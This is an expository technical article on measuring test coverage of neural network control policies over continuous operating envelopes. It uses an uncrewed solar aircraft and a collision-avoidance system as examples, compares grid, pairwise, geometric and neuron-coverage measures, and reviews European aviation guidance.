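# Measuring test coverage over continuous operating envelopes for neural network policies

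## What an operating envelope is, and why testing leaves gaps in it

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a controlled machine has to work. For an aircraft, these include airspeed, altitude and load; for a car, they include road speed, slope and grip. Aviation and road-vehicle regulators call this set the operational design domain. Most of the conditions vary continuously, so an envelope contains infinitely many combinations, but an evaluator can test only a finite number before the machine enters service. Measuring test coverage over an envelope means working out how much the evaluator can justifiably infer from those tests about the untested combinations. Flight-control engineers have faced this problem for decades. Neural networks make it harder because their behaviour comes from training, and no engineer sets what a network does at a particular speed or altitude.

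### The vocabulary, on one aircraft

HAP-ALPHA is an uncrewed solar aircraft of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), with a wingspan of about 27 metres and a projected weight of 136 kg. Its flight control software adjusts to airspeed and altitude. *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System* (Weiser, 2025) describes how DLR tested that software in simulation. Engineers designed the software by hand, without a neural network, but the same vocabulary applies to neural network policies.

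A policy is a function that turns what a system observes into its next action. HAP-ALPHA's policy takes measurements such as pitch angle and airspeed and outputs control surface deflections. Each deflection changes how the aircraft moves, which changes the next measurements, so the policy and aircraft form a closed loop. An evaluator who looks at the policy alone cannot tell whether a small error in one action will fade or grow over the next few seconds, so the tests have to run the whole loop.

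An operating point is one value for each of the listed conditions, for example 10 metres per second at 40,000 feet. If speed and altitude are the only axes, HAP-ALPHA's envelope is roughly a rectangle, from 8 to 12 metres per second and from sea level to 80,000 feet.

A requirement is a statement about a run that a measurement can show to be true or false. One of HAP-ALPHA's requirements is that the load factor, the force on the airframe in multiples of its weight, stays below 2 g when a gust hits. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts any violation of such a specification as a failure. The margin is how far a run stayed from failing. If the load factor peaks at 1.7 g, the margin is 0.3 g. At 2 g the margin is zero and the run has just failed, and at 2.39 g the margin is −0.39 g. Formal languages for stating requirements on continuous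 signals have a built-in measure of this kind, called robustness, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains.

The failure region is the set of operating points at which the policy breaks its requirement. Write E for the envelope and m(p) for the margin at an operating point p, with the gust held fixed. The failure region is then

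F = { p in E : m(p) ≤ 0 }.

A test campaign gives the values m(p₁), m(p₂), …, m(pₙ). If all of them are positive, the evaluator knows that none of the n tested points lies in F. The evaluator also wants to know whether F is empty, or at least small, but cannot determine this from the n values alone, because F could have any shape that fits between the tested points.

### How engineers tested controllers before networks

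The classical way to build a controller for a wide envelope is gain scheduling. An aircraft responds differently at different speeds and altitudes, and its equations are nonlinear, which makes it hard to design a controller from them directly. Near any one steady flight condition, though, a linear approximation works well, and engineers have good tools for linear systems. Leith and Leithead's *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design* describes the usual steps. The engineer picks the variables that best capture how the aircraft's behaviour changes, commonly speed and altitude, and chooses a number of steady operating points. At each point, the engineer approximates the aircraft with a linear model and designs a linear controller for it. The finished controller reads the current speed and altitude and blends the neighbouring designs, usually by linear interpolation. For example, if a gain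 (the strength of the correction for a given error) is 0.6 at 9 metres per second and 0.4 at 11, linear interpolation gives 0.5 at 10. If behaviour between the points looks unsatisfactory, the engineer adds another design point and tries again.

A controller can have only a few design points. *Gain Scheduling*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, shows a pitch controller with four operating points, marked on a chart that extends to Mach 2.4 and 80,000 feet.

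Testing followed the same pattern. Weiser's campaign ran each disturbance scenario at three altitudes and four speeds. *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode* (Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, 2011) describes standard practice for piloted aircraft as linear analysis around many steady flight conditions, backed by large numbers of randomised simulations of the full nonlinear equations. According to *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, by Bates, Mannchen and colleagues, the European industry lays a grid over the flight envelope. At each grid point, engineers check every combination of the extreme values of the aircraft's uncertain quantities, such as its mass or centre of gravity. Five uncertain quantities give 2⁵ = 32 combinations per grid point, and twenty give more than a million.

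Aviation law allows applicants, within limits, to infer that an aeroplane complies in conditions they have not tested. The United States rule for large aeroplanes, *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance* (eCFR), requires an aeroplane to meet each flight requirement at every appropriate combination of weight and centre of gravity in the loading range. The applicant must systematically investigate each probable combination only if compliance "cannot be reasonably inferred from combinations investigated".

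The inference was well supported for a gain-scheduled controller. The engineers knew what the controller did between two design points because they had chosen the interpolation rule, and each interpolated gain lay between two values they had already examined. With two or three axes, a grid could be reasonably fine without needing too many test points. Some blending methods also come with a proof. Leith and Leithead cite one that ensures stability at the interpolated points, though it requires a somewhat conservative design.

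Engineers relied on stability margins to cover much of the remaining space between test points. These are margins as defined above, where the requirement is that the loop stays stable. Bates and colleagues give the standard minimum as 6 decibels of gain and 35 degrees of phase. Six decibels is a factor of two, so the aircraft can respond up to twice as strongly to its controls as the model predicts, or down to half as strongly, before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin leaves similar room for delay. An aircraft that responds somewhat more strongly at 10 metres per second than at 9 will therefore remain stable under a controller designed for 9. If a controller passed at one point with a healthy margin, the result also held at nearby points, and engineers could estimate how far it extended.

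### Where the classical practice failed

Gain scheduling had less theoretical support than its good record suggests. Shamma and Athans, in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, warn that without a sound analysis, gain-scheduled designs have no guarantee of performance or even stability. Most of the existing theorems require conditions to change slowly. Leith and Leithead observe that designers often invoke these theorems but rarely work out how slow the changes must be for their particular aircraft.

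Bernhardsson and Åström reproduce an example of what can happen otherwise. The system is an oscillator with the equation

ÿ + 0.2ẏ + (1 + 0.5θ)y = u,

where u is the control input and θ is a condition that can take any value from −1 to 1, shifting the stiffness of the oscillator. The controller adapts to θ. For every constant θ it gives the same quick, well-damped response and has good stability margins. Let θ vary as cos(2t), however, and the oscillations grow without limit. The stiffness now changes at about twice the oscillator's natural frequency, which is the rhythm at which a child pumps a swing, and the controller does not take out the energy that this feeds in. An evaluator could test every value of θ between −1 and 1, holding each one constant, and record nothing but passes.

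A more serious case is the falling-leaf mode of the F/A-18 fighter, an out-of-control motion in which the aircraft rocks from side to side as it drops. Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas report in *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode* that engineers did not detect the mode when they verified the original control law, and that several aircraft were lost to it. A stable linear system recovers from a disturbance of any size, but a nonlinear one may recover only from disturbances that leave it close enough to steady flight, and margins calculated from linear models do not show how close that is. The original control law had classical margins similar to those of the revised law that suppressed the motion, although more advanced linear methods did distinguish the two. The choice of test points was only part of the problem, since engineers also lacked accurate models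 of the motion.

Checking only the extremes can also miss the worst case. Bates and colleagues analysed a Harrier control law at seven flight conditions, with five uncertain quantities. At three of the conditions, the worst combination of values lay inside the ranges, not at the corners that the industry's procedure would have checked. The effect was modest. At one of these three conditions, the corner checks gave a gain margin of 15.5 decibels and the fuller analysis gave 14, partly because the fuller analysis used slightly stricter criteria.

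The HAP-ALPHA tests illustrate how much a grid can miss. The gridded tests reached 100 percent on three measures of code coverage, which count the statements, decisions and conditions in the software that the tests have exercised, and about 96 percent of the tests passed. Weiser then used an optimiser to search continuously over speed, altitude, the length and angle of the gust, and seven uncertain properties of the aircraft. It found a load factor of 2.39 g at 62,000 feet and 12 metres per second, in a short and nearly vertical gust. It also found runs in which the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed and others in which it fell below stalling speed. The load factor was not very surprising, because some of the gridded gust tests had already failed. The speed violations are better evidence of a gap in the grid, because in thousands of random follow-up runs they appeared only with the unfavourable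 aerodynamic values that the optimiser had picked out, and the grid did not vary those values.

### What a trained network changes

Suppose DLR replaced the gain schedule with a neural network. Training would adjust the network's weights, perhaps many thousands of them, until the simulated aircraft flew well in the conditions it encountered. Nobody would have chosen what the network does at 10 metres per second, or required its behaviour there to lie between its behaviour at 9 and at 11. An engineer could still calculate a stability margin at a single operating point by approximating the network linearly there, but would not know how the controller changes on the way to the next point, as they would with a gain table. Manganaris and colleagues list the known weaknesses of learned robot policies as poor interpretability, poor performance in situations unlike those of training, and vulnerability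 to inputs that an adversary has altered. Most networks compute continuous functions, but whether that smoothness lets an evaluator infer anything from two neighbouring passed tests is disputed.

Code coverage is also much less informative for a neural network policy. The code of a gain-scheduled controller branches depending on the situation, so a test set has to be varied to reach every branch. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a single run executes nearly all of its code.

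The number of runs a grid needs also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten values per axis, a grid over speed and altitude needs 100 runs, and adding the length and angle of the gust raises that to 10,000. Covering the eleven quantities in Weiser's search would take 10¹¹ runs, or more than 3,000 years at one run per second. Neural networks are attractive partly because they can handle many inputs at once, including camera images with thousands of pixels. But a policy that uses a camera may react to the light, the weather or the paint on a runway, and each of these adds another axis.

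### Three kinds of untested condition

A policy can fail at an untested condition in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A policy may fail at a condition between tested points, which is called an interpolation failure. For example, it may pass at 9 and 11 metres per second but fail at 10. All of these values are ordinary, and nothing warns the operator when the aircraft reaches the failing condition. More tests at better-chosen points can find such a failure.

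The condition may also lie outside the tested range, as when a gust carries HAP-ALPHA to 13 metres per second after tests that stopped at 12. Testing more points inside the range does not help, but the aircraft measures its airspeed, so a simple check can detect this and switch to a fallback. In hand-written software, the tester may discover this possibility from the code. Weiser's coverage reports showed that normal flight left some decisions untested, including the handling of airspeeds beyond the envelope, and these gaps guided the design of the failure and wind-shear tests. A network usually has no such branch for a coverage report to list as untested.

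The hardest case is a condition that differs from the tested ones in a quantity nobody listed. The aircraft may pass at 10 metres per second and 40,000 feet, then fail at the same point because ice has changed the shape of its wing. The oscillator is an example, since its tests specified the value of θ but not how fast θ changes. The F/A-18 is partly one too, since its linear analyses left out how far a disturbance had already thrown the aircraft from steady flight. A finer grid cannot expose such a failure, because every point on the grid has the same value of the missing quantity. A monitor that watches only the listed quantities cannot catch it either.

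### Five answers to "was this enough?"

Evaluators have proposed five ways to decide whether a policy has been tested enough. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers the methods behind the last three.

- The tests are enough when they have reached every region of the envelope, or every combination of listed conditions, at least once.
- The tests are enough when they have activated every part of the network, such as each of its neurons, at least once.
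- No number of tests is enough, and the evaluator should prove that the closed loop meets its requirement at every point of a region.
- The tests are enough when an optimiser has searched hard for an operating point at which the policy fails and has found none.
- The tests are enough when they sample conditions as often as these occur in use and show, with a stated confidence, that failures are rarer than an agreed limit.

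## The case for exercising every region of the envelope

The simplest of the five answers is to run at least one test in every region of the envelope. A trained network has no interpolation rule that guarantees its behavior between tests, so passing tests elsewhere gives the evaluator no direct evidence about an untested region.

A large test campaign can easily leave regions of the envelope untested. Researchers at DLR, the centre that tested HAP-ALPHA, had collected 1.97 million rows of simulation data on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides the system's envelope into 192,000 regions and finds that the data fell in only 6,455 of them, or 3.36 percent. A pass rate calculated from those rows would describe only that small part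 of the envelope.

A coverage measure shows the evaluator which regions are untested and therefore what to test next. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a prototype that picks missing combinations of driving conditions and synthesises camera images to match them. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026), from the self-driving company Nuro, includes a synthetic scene that was generated from a plain-language description and fills a coverage gap.

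Coverage in this sense gives rare conditions the same weight as common ones because ordinary operation produces almost no data on the rare ones. If the evaluator does not test a gust that an aircraft meets once in ten years, nobody will learn how the policy handles it until it happens. This means some effort goes into conditions that may never occur. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this, and would let an applicant leave out very improbable combinations if the certification authority agrees.

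### Counting bins

To measure coverage, an evaluator divides each axis of the envelope into intervals, which together form a grid. Each cell of the grid is a bin, and a bin is covered once at least one test falls inside it. The evaluator can require coverage of single intervals, of pairs of intervals on different axes, or of every bin. The same tests give very different coverage figures under these three requirements.

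One formula describes them all. Suppose the envelope has d axes and the evaluator cuts axis i into bᵢ intervals. For any set A of axes, let M(A) be the product of the bᵢ on those axes, which is the number of combinations that exist, and let N(A) be the number of those combinations that the tests touched. Then t-way coverage is

C_t = Σ N(A) / Σ M(A),

where both sums run over every set A of exactly t axes. With t = 1 this is per-axis coverage, which asks only whether each interval of each axis has had a test. With t = 2 it is pairwise coverage. With t = d there is only one set of axes, and the formula gives coverage of the full product, meaning every bin of the grid.

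An example with six data points from Cheng and colleagues carries over easily to HAP-ALPHA. Speed has slow, middle and fast intervals, altitude has low, middle and high ones, and gust length has short, medium and long ones. Three tests are fast, low and long; two are in the middle on every axis; and one is slow, high and short. The tests cover every interval of every axis, so per-axis coverage is 9 out of 9, or 100 percent. Each of the three pairs of axes has nine combinations, of which the tests cover three, so pairwise coverage is 9 out of 27, or 33 percent. The full grid also has 27 bins, of which the tests cover three, or 11 percent.

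DLR's optimiser found the 2.39 g load factor on HAP-ALPHA at high speed and high altitude, in a short gust. The six tests would have missed it despite their perfect per-axis score. The pairwise measure would have listed high speed with high altitude as an untested combination.

Per-axis coverage needs few tests because it ignores combinations of values across axes, which also makes it a weak measure. Latin hypercube sampling, a common way of spreading tests, puts exactly one test in each interval of each axis. With ten intervals per axis, ten tests give full per-axis coverage however many axes there are, but they cover only 10 of the 100 combinations of intervals on any two axes.

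One test per bin is a weak requirement, and Cheng and colleagues let experts strengthen it by assigning weights to intervals. If every interval has a weight of two, each interval needs two tests and each pair of intervals needs four (2 × 2). Under those weights, the same six tests score 15 out of 18 on per-axis coverage and 18 out of 108 on pairwise coverage.

### How the number of bins grows

Every added axis multiplies the size of the full product. Pairs and triples grow much more slowly, because adding an axis only adds its combinations with one or two of the others. With three intervals per axis, the counts are:

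| Axes | Single intervals | Pairs | Triples | Full product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 405 | 3,240 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,710 | 30,780 | 3,486,784,401 |
| 50 | 150 | 11,025 | 529,200 | about 7 × 10²³ |

(For 20 axes, Cheng and colleagues print 10,260 triples, which appears to be a slip: there are 1,140 sets of three axes with 27 combinations each.)

Even with only two intervals per axis, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test as axes are added. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, observe that a driving function can easily have 50 relevant conditions, and that with two values each, full coverage would take at least 2⁵⁰ tests, about 10¹⁵. Finer intervals also add combinations quickly. Halving every interval on 20 axes multiplies the number of combinations by 2²⁰, or about a million.

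Pairwise coverage needs even fewer tests than there are pairs, since a single test on 20 axes covers 190 pairs at once. Cheng and Yan prove that, for fixed t, the number of tests needed for t-way coverage grows at most polynomially with the number of axes. This makes pairs or triples the natural compromise for a large envelope.

Testing conditions in small combinations assumes that failures depend on only a few conditions at a time. A test set that covers every pair and triple of conditions can still miss a failure that requires a particular speed, altitude, gust length and gust angle together. Nothing in a network's structure rules out such failures, and the evaluator cannot tell from the coverage score whether the policy has any.

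Some combinations, such as snow on the road in extreme heat, cannot occur, and an accurate measure should leave them out of the total. Cheng and colleagues prove that, when logical rules exclude combinations, calculating exact coverage of the full product is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. For pairs or triples, a program only has to check whether each small combination can occur.

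Another way to handle a high-dimensional envelope is to reduce it to fewer dimensions before measuring coverage. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) does this for policies that learn by trial and error in simulation. Kusari maps every state the policy has visited onto a plane using t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. Coverage is the share of cells occupied on a grid over that plane. Kusari also steered the simulator towards starting states unlike those already visited. On a standard task, balancing a pole on a cart, this raised coverage by 19.5 percent and the reward per episode by 42.3 percent after 1,000 episodes, averaged over 50 runs.

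Kusari calls the measure "pseudo-coverage", with good reason. The grid extends only as far as the states visited, so unvisited parts of the envelope do not lower the score. A cell of the flattened map also has no fixed meaning in terms of speed or angle, so it is hard to turn an empty cell into a test. The method is more useful for varying training than for showing a regulator that testing was complete.

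### Measuring gaps without a grid

A grid's score depends on where its lines fall. Two nearly identical tests can cover two bins if a grid line runs between them, while two tests at opposite corners of one bin cover only that bin. Geometric measures avoid this by using the distances between tests or how evenly the tests fill the space. Because the axes have different units, the evaluator first rescales each to run from 0 to 1.

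Dispersion measures the largest gap. For tests p₁, …, pₙ in an envelope E it is

δ = max over x in E of ( min over i of ‖x − pᵢ‖ ),

the distance from the most isolated point of the envelope to its nearest test. Equivalently, it is the radius of the largest empty ball whose centre lies in the envelope. Take HAP-ALPHA's speed range of 8 to 12 metres per second as the only axis, left in its own units for clarity. Tests at 8.5, 9.5, 10.5 and 11.5 have a dispersion of 0.5 metres per second. Tests at 8.4, 8.8, 9.2 and 9.6 have a dispersion of 2.4, because the top speed of 12 is that far from the nearest test.

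Star discrepancy measures unevenness. The evaluator considers every box that has one corner at the origin, and compares the share of tests inside the box with the share of the envelope's volume that the box takes up:

D* = sup over x in [0,1]ᵈ of | (number of tests in [0, x)) / n − volume of [0, x) |.

The four tests at 8.4 to 9.6 metres per second all lie in the lowest 40 percent of the speed range. A box that ends just beyond 9.6 contains all four tests but only 40 percent of the volume, so the star discrepancy is 0.6, compared with 0.125 for the four evenly spaced tests.

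Star discrepancy and dispersion can disagree. If an evaluator spreads thousands of tests evenly but leaves a hole covering one percent of the envelope, star discrepancy barely changes, while dispersion reflects the hole's full size. Dispersion is therefore more relevant to an evaluator worried about missing a failure region between tests. Star discrepancy is better for judging whether averages over the tests, such as a mean margin, represent the whole envelope.

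Simpler geometric measures have worse defects. Stefani and colleagues review earlier work on the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the tests. Holes inside the hull, where there are no tests, still count as covered. Another measure adds up the volumes of spheres of fixed radius around each test, but the result depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100 percent.

The number of tests needed to reduce dispersion still grows exponentially with dimension. Halving the largest gap in d dimensions takes about 2ᵈ times as many tests, which is four times as many for two axes and about 2,000 times as many for the eleven quantities in the HAP-ALPHA search. Dispersion also measures only distance, and whether a pass at one point still holds at that distance depends on the policy and the aircraft.

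### What the European regulator asks for

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of a concept paper setting out what it expects of machine learning. The paper lists numbered objectives for applicants and how EASA anticipates they will meet them. Two of the objectives directly concern coverage.

Under objective DM-08, the applicant should verify that the test data cover the whole operational design domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Under objective LM-16, which concerns the trained model, the applicant should cover all pairs of the domain's parameters when evaluating performance and the whole domain when checking stability. Stability here means that small disturbances to the input, such as sensor noise, do not upset the network's output, which is different from closed-loop stability.

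As one possible method, EASA describes dividing the input space into hypercubes, which are bins in several dimensions, and counting the data points in each. It does not say how fine the bins should be or what level of completeness is necessary, and it adds that applicants will have to assess completeness case by case, usually with a good deal of expert judgement. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace ran an early trial of the idea, but according to Stefani and colleagues, they checked only combinations of two categories, mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result by eye.

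Stefani and colleagues take completeness to mean that every relevant bin of the full product contains a test, which is stricter than the wording of the requirement. The guidance could support that reading for data and stability, but for performance it mentions only pairs.

All of this is still guidance. In November 2025, EASA published proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for comment, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for particular fields of aviation. In September 2026 the agency was still "moving toward domain-specific requirements", according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

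EASA (2026) also opened a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment from June until 12 August. It covers reinforcement learning for the first time, which matters for control because trial and error in simulation is a common way to train a policy. In a paper for a regulators' conference in September, EASA (2026) listed both the new issue and the specifications as proposals.

Industry is writing its own standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning. SAE International in the United States calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, calls it ED-324. The draft went out for comment on 1 August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. Slides from that month on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but in its annual report, released that June,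 EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development.

### The VerticalCAS study

Stefani and colleagues tried to turn the requirement into a procedure that an applicant could follow. The evaluator first merges closely related conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain, and checks that merging them hides no dangerous difference. The evaluator then analyzes how the remaining conditions depend on one another in order to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. The next step is to divide the remaining combinations into bins and compare the bins with the tests already run. The evaluator runs new tests for any untested bins, and testing is complete only when coverage reaches 100 percent.

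Their example, VerticalCAS, advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Five variables describe an encounter:

- the intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's own aircraft, from −1,500 to 1,500 feet, in 100 bins of 30 feet;
- the own aircraft's vertical rate, from −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute, in 32 bins;
- the intruder's vertical rate, over the same range, in 32 bins;
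- the time to closest approach, from 0 to 60 seconds, in 60 bins;
- the previous advisory, which has nine possible values.

Multiplying these gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 bins. Stefani and colleagues then collapsed two variables to a single bin each, which left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 bins. They collapsed the previous advisory because it keeps successive advisories consistent and does not describe the geometry of the encounter, and the intruder's vertical rate because the intruder flew level in all their scenarios.

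Two physical constraints reduced the number further. One is a bound on altitude. A conflict, in the study's terms, means that the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically at closest approach. With the intruder in level flight, only the own aircraft can close the gap, at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. If τ is the number of seconds left, the largest relative altitude from which a conflict is still possible is

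h_max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

Ten seconds before closest approach, the bound is 100 + 533 = 633 feet. An intruder 700 feet above cannot become a conflict even if the own aircraft climbs at its maximum rate, so the evaluator can exclude that bin. At about 26 seconds or more before closest approach, the bound is at least 1,500 feet, so the evaluator cannot exclude any part of the altitude range.

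The other constraint removes diverging encounters, in which the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. The vertical distance is growing in these encounters, and Stefani and colleagues class them as non-critical. Applying both constraints left 76,416 bins.

| Grid | Bins | Bins touched | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| After collapsing two variables | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
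| After the physical constraints as well | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

Coverage fell when the grid shrank because more than two thirds of the touched bins lay in the part that the constraints removed. The data came from earlier work with other aims, so the low figures are not a criticism of the system. Rows from one simulated encounter also tend to cluster, and there were about 300 rows for every bin touched. The procedure produced a list of 74,415 bins still to test. Stefani and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and do not report any runs that filled those bins.

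The data would compare very differently with the pairwise requirement in objective LM-16. On the three remaining axes, the 192,000-bin grid has 11,120 pairs of intervals, and 6,000 well-placed data points could cover them all. The data touched more than 6,000 bins, so the same number of bins, spread differently, could have given complete pairwise coverage with full-product coverage of about 3 percent. An applicant and a regulator may therefore mean very different amounts of testing by "complete".

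### How much a covered bin is worth

A single data point marks a bin as covered, whatever the policy did there. In VerticalCAS, a bin spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and one second. It therefore contains a continuous range of encounters, and the policy can pass at the one tested point yet fail in a region elsewhere in the bin. Stefani and colleagues make the same point with a model from software testing, in which a test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty part, this disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches an output that somebody checks. Covering a bin guarantees only the first condition.

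Evaluators accept one test per bin because they believe the policy behaves similarly throughout the bin. Cheng and Yan call this a "believed equivalence". It rests on expert judgement and holds only until a test contradicts it. For a camera system that detects vehicles ahead, for example, experts may put all sunny, straight roads in one bin, until the system fails to detect a white vehicle on a sunny, straight road covered in snow. Unless the developers repair the system, the evaluator then has to split the bin.

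Splitting a bin lowers coverage that was previously complete, by an amount that depends on the measure. With 20 conditions of three values each, splitting one value in two creates a new value that forms 57 pairs with the values of the other 19 conditions. The failing test already covers 19 of these pairs, so two more tests can restore full pairwise coverage. The same split adds 3¹⁹ bins (more than a billion) to the full product. A score of 100 percent is therefore always relative to the current list of bins, which may later turn out to be too coarse.

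Full coverage is also hard to reach in closed-loop simulation, because a policy that works keeps the aircraft away from the most dangerous bins. Runs that start from ordinary encounters will rarely reach those bins, so the evaluator has to start simulations there. No policy could pass some of these simulations. With one second left and 30 feet between the aircraft, even the maximum vertical rate increases the separation to only about 83 feet, still within the 100-foot threshold. A failure in such a bin is weak evidence about the policy, so the evaluator needs to identify the bins where failure is unavoidable before interpreting the results.

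Leaving bins off the grid is more serious, because no later step recovers them. In the VerticalCAS study, collapsing two variables removed 55,104,000 bins and the physical constraints removed 115,584, so the collapse accounts for 99.8 percent of the reduction. The collapse is also harder to justify than the altitude bound. The previous advisory is one of the policy's inputs, so the policy may respond differently to the same geometry after "climb" than after "descend", yet one test now represents all nine previous advisories. The study dropped the intruder's vertical rate because the existing scenarios never varied it, but a coverage measure is supposed to reveal such omissions. The same data would have touched at most 9 × 6,455 = 58,095 bins on the original grid, or about 0.1 percent of that grid.

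The altitude bound also depends on the intruder flying level. If the intruder can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute as well, the bound at ten seconds rises from 633 to 1,167 feet. Stefani and colleagues note this and give the rule for adjusting the bound.

The exclusion of diverging encounters is harder to defend. The altitude and vertical-rate bins are symmetric about zero, so this rule alone removes half the grid, or 96,000 bins. The altitude bound removes only another 19,584. Stefani and colleagues maintain that the procedure discards no safety-relevant combination, but a diverging encounter stays harmless only if the aircraft keeps diverging, and its vertical motion depends on the advice of the policy under test. If the policy wrongly told a descending pilot to climb back towards the intruder, the error would occur in bins that the evaluator has excluded.

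Some diverging encounters are dangerous even if the policy does nothing. Suppose the own aircraft is 30 feet below the intruder and descending at 200 feet per minute, five seconds before closest approach. The separation will grow to only about 47 feet by then, which is a conflict by the study's threshold. The pilot needs to descend faster, and a test should check whether the policy advises this. A safer rule would keep every bin from which some sequence of advisories can lead to a conflict.

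Stefani and colleagues respond to the objection that a single test point proves little about its bin by calling coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety". Coverage shows that the evaluator exercised a region, and other evidence has to show that the policy behaved correctly there. They suggest planting deliberate faults to see whether the tests in a bin would catch them. This is a fair answer, and the basic case for knowing where the tests fell still holds. However, it does not help with combinations excluded from the grid, which get neither tests nor any of the other evidence. "Necessary" is also too strong if a mathematical proof can establish that the policy is safe throughout a region without any test runs.

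Stefani and colleagues name another limit, which a finer grid cannot remove. The network may group conditions differently from the bins. Two encounters in neighbouring bins, or even in the same one, can produce very different activity inside the network, while encounters far apart on the grid can produce nearly the same activity. They therefore regard coverage of the conditions and coverage of the network's internal representation as complementary.

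## The case for measuring coverage inside the network

A network may group conditions differently from the bins of a grid, so some testers count the parts of the network that the tests have exercised instead of measuring coverage of the envelope.

Measuring coverage inside the network adapts the code coverage used for ordinary software. Code coverage reveals little about a network because the code hardly branches, and the logic lies in the neurons, small units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a number. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) therefore argued for counting active neurons instead. In most of the networks they tested, one randomly chosen input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons.

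Their testing tool also darkened a road photograph on which a steering network had correctly turned left. On the darker version the network turned right, which would have sent the car into a guardrail. A grid would put both photographs in the same bin unless brightness was one of the listed conditions.

Many networks use rectified linear units, neurons that output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron that outputs zero has no influence on later layers. In a network with only these units, each pattern of active (nonzero) neurons gives a single linear formula from input to output. The policy then resembles a gain schedule with one set of gains for each pattern, except that both the gains and the boundaries between patterns are learned. Ideally, a test suite would cover every pattern at least once, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, so practical measures require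 much less.

### Neuron coverage on four neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test:

NC = (number of neurons with output above t in some test) / (number of neurons).

Take an invented policy for HAP-ALPHA with four neurons in two layers. Its inputs are speed s and altitude a, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the envelope. The neurons compute

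n₁ = max(0, s − a), n₂ = max(0, a − 0.5),

n₃ = max(0, n₁ − n₂), n₄ = max(0, 2n₂ − n₁).

Two tests give these outputs:

| Test | s | a | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m/s, 20,000 ft | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 m/s, 60,000 ft | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of zero, each test activates two of the four neurons, or 50 percent. The two tests activate different neurons, so together they reach 100 percent. If the evaluator raises the threshold to 0.3, n₂ no longer counts and coverage drops to 75 percent, and at 0.5 coverage is zero.

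The perfect score at zero leaves a great deal untested. At 12 metres per second and 62,000 feet, where DLR's optimiser found the 2.39 g load factor, n₁ is 0.225 and n₂ is 0.275. Both first-layer neurons are active there, which happened in neither test, so the policy follows an untested linear formula.

### Finer measures

Later measures make a full score harder to reach. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) defines the main ones, several of which are based on the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data.

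K-multisection neuron coverage divides this range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If training covered HAP-ALPHA's whole envelope, the two tests reach two sections per neuron. With k = 10, the four neurons have 40 sections in total, and the tests reach 8 of them, or 20 percent.

Neuron boundary coverage counts the regions outside each neuron's training range, one below it and one above it. A run at 13 metres per second and sea level pushes n₁ and n₃ to 1.25, above their training maximum of 1, so it covers two of the eight regions. No test can reach the four lower regions, because the training minimum is zero and these neurons never output less than that.

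Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), an established criterion for safety-critical software, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Their sign-sign version counts a pair of neurons in adjacent layers as covered when each of the two switches on or off between two tests while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its on/off state.

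The four-neuron network has four such pairs, and the two tests cover none of them because n₁ and n₂ both switch. A third test, at 12 metres per second and 62,000 feet, covers two of the four pairs because, compared with the first test, only n₂ switches in the first layer, and n₃ and n₄ both switch with it.

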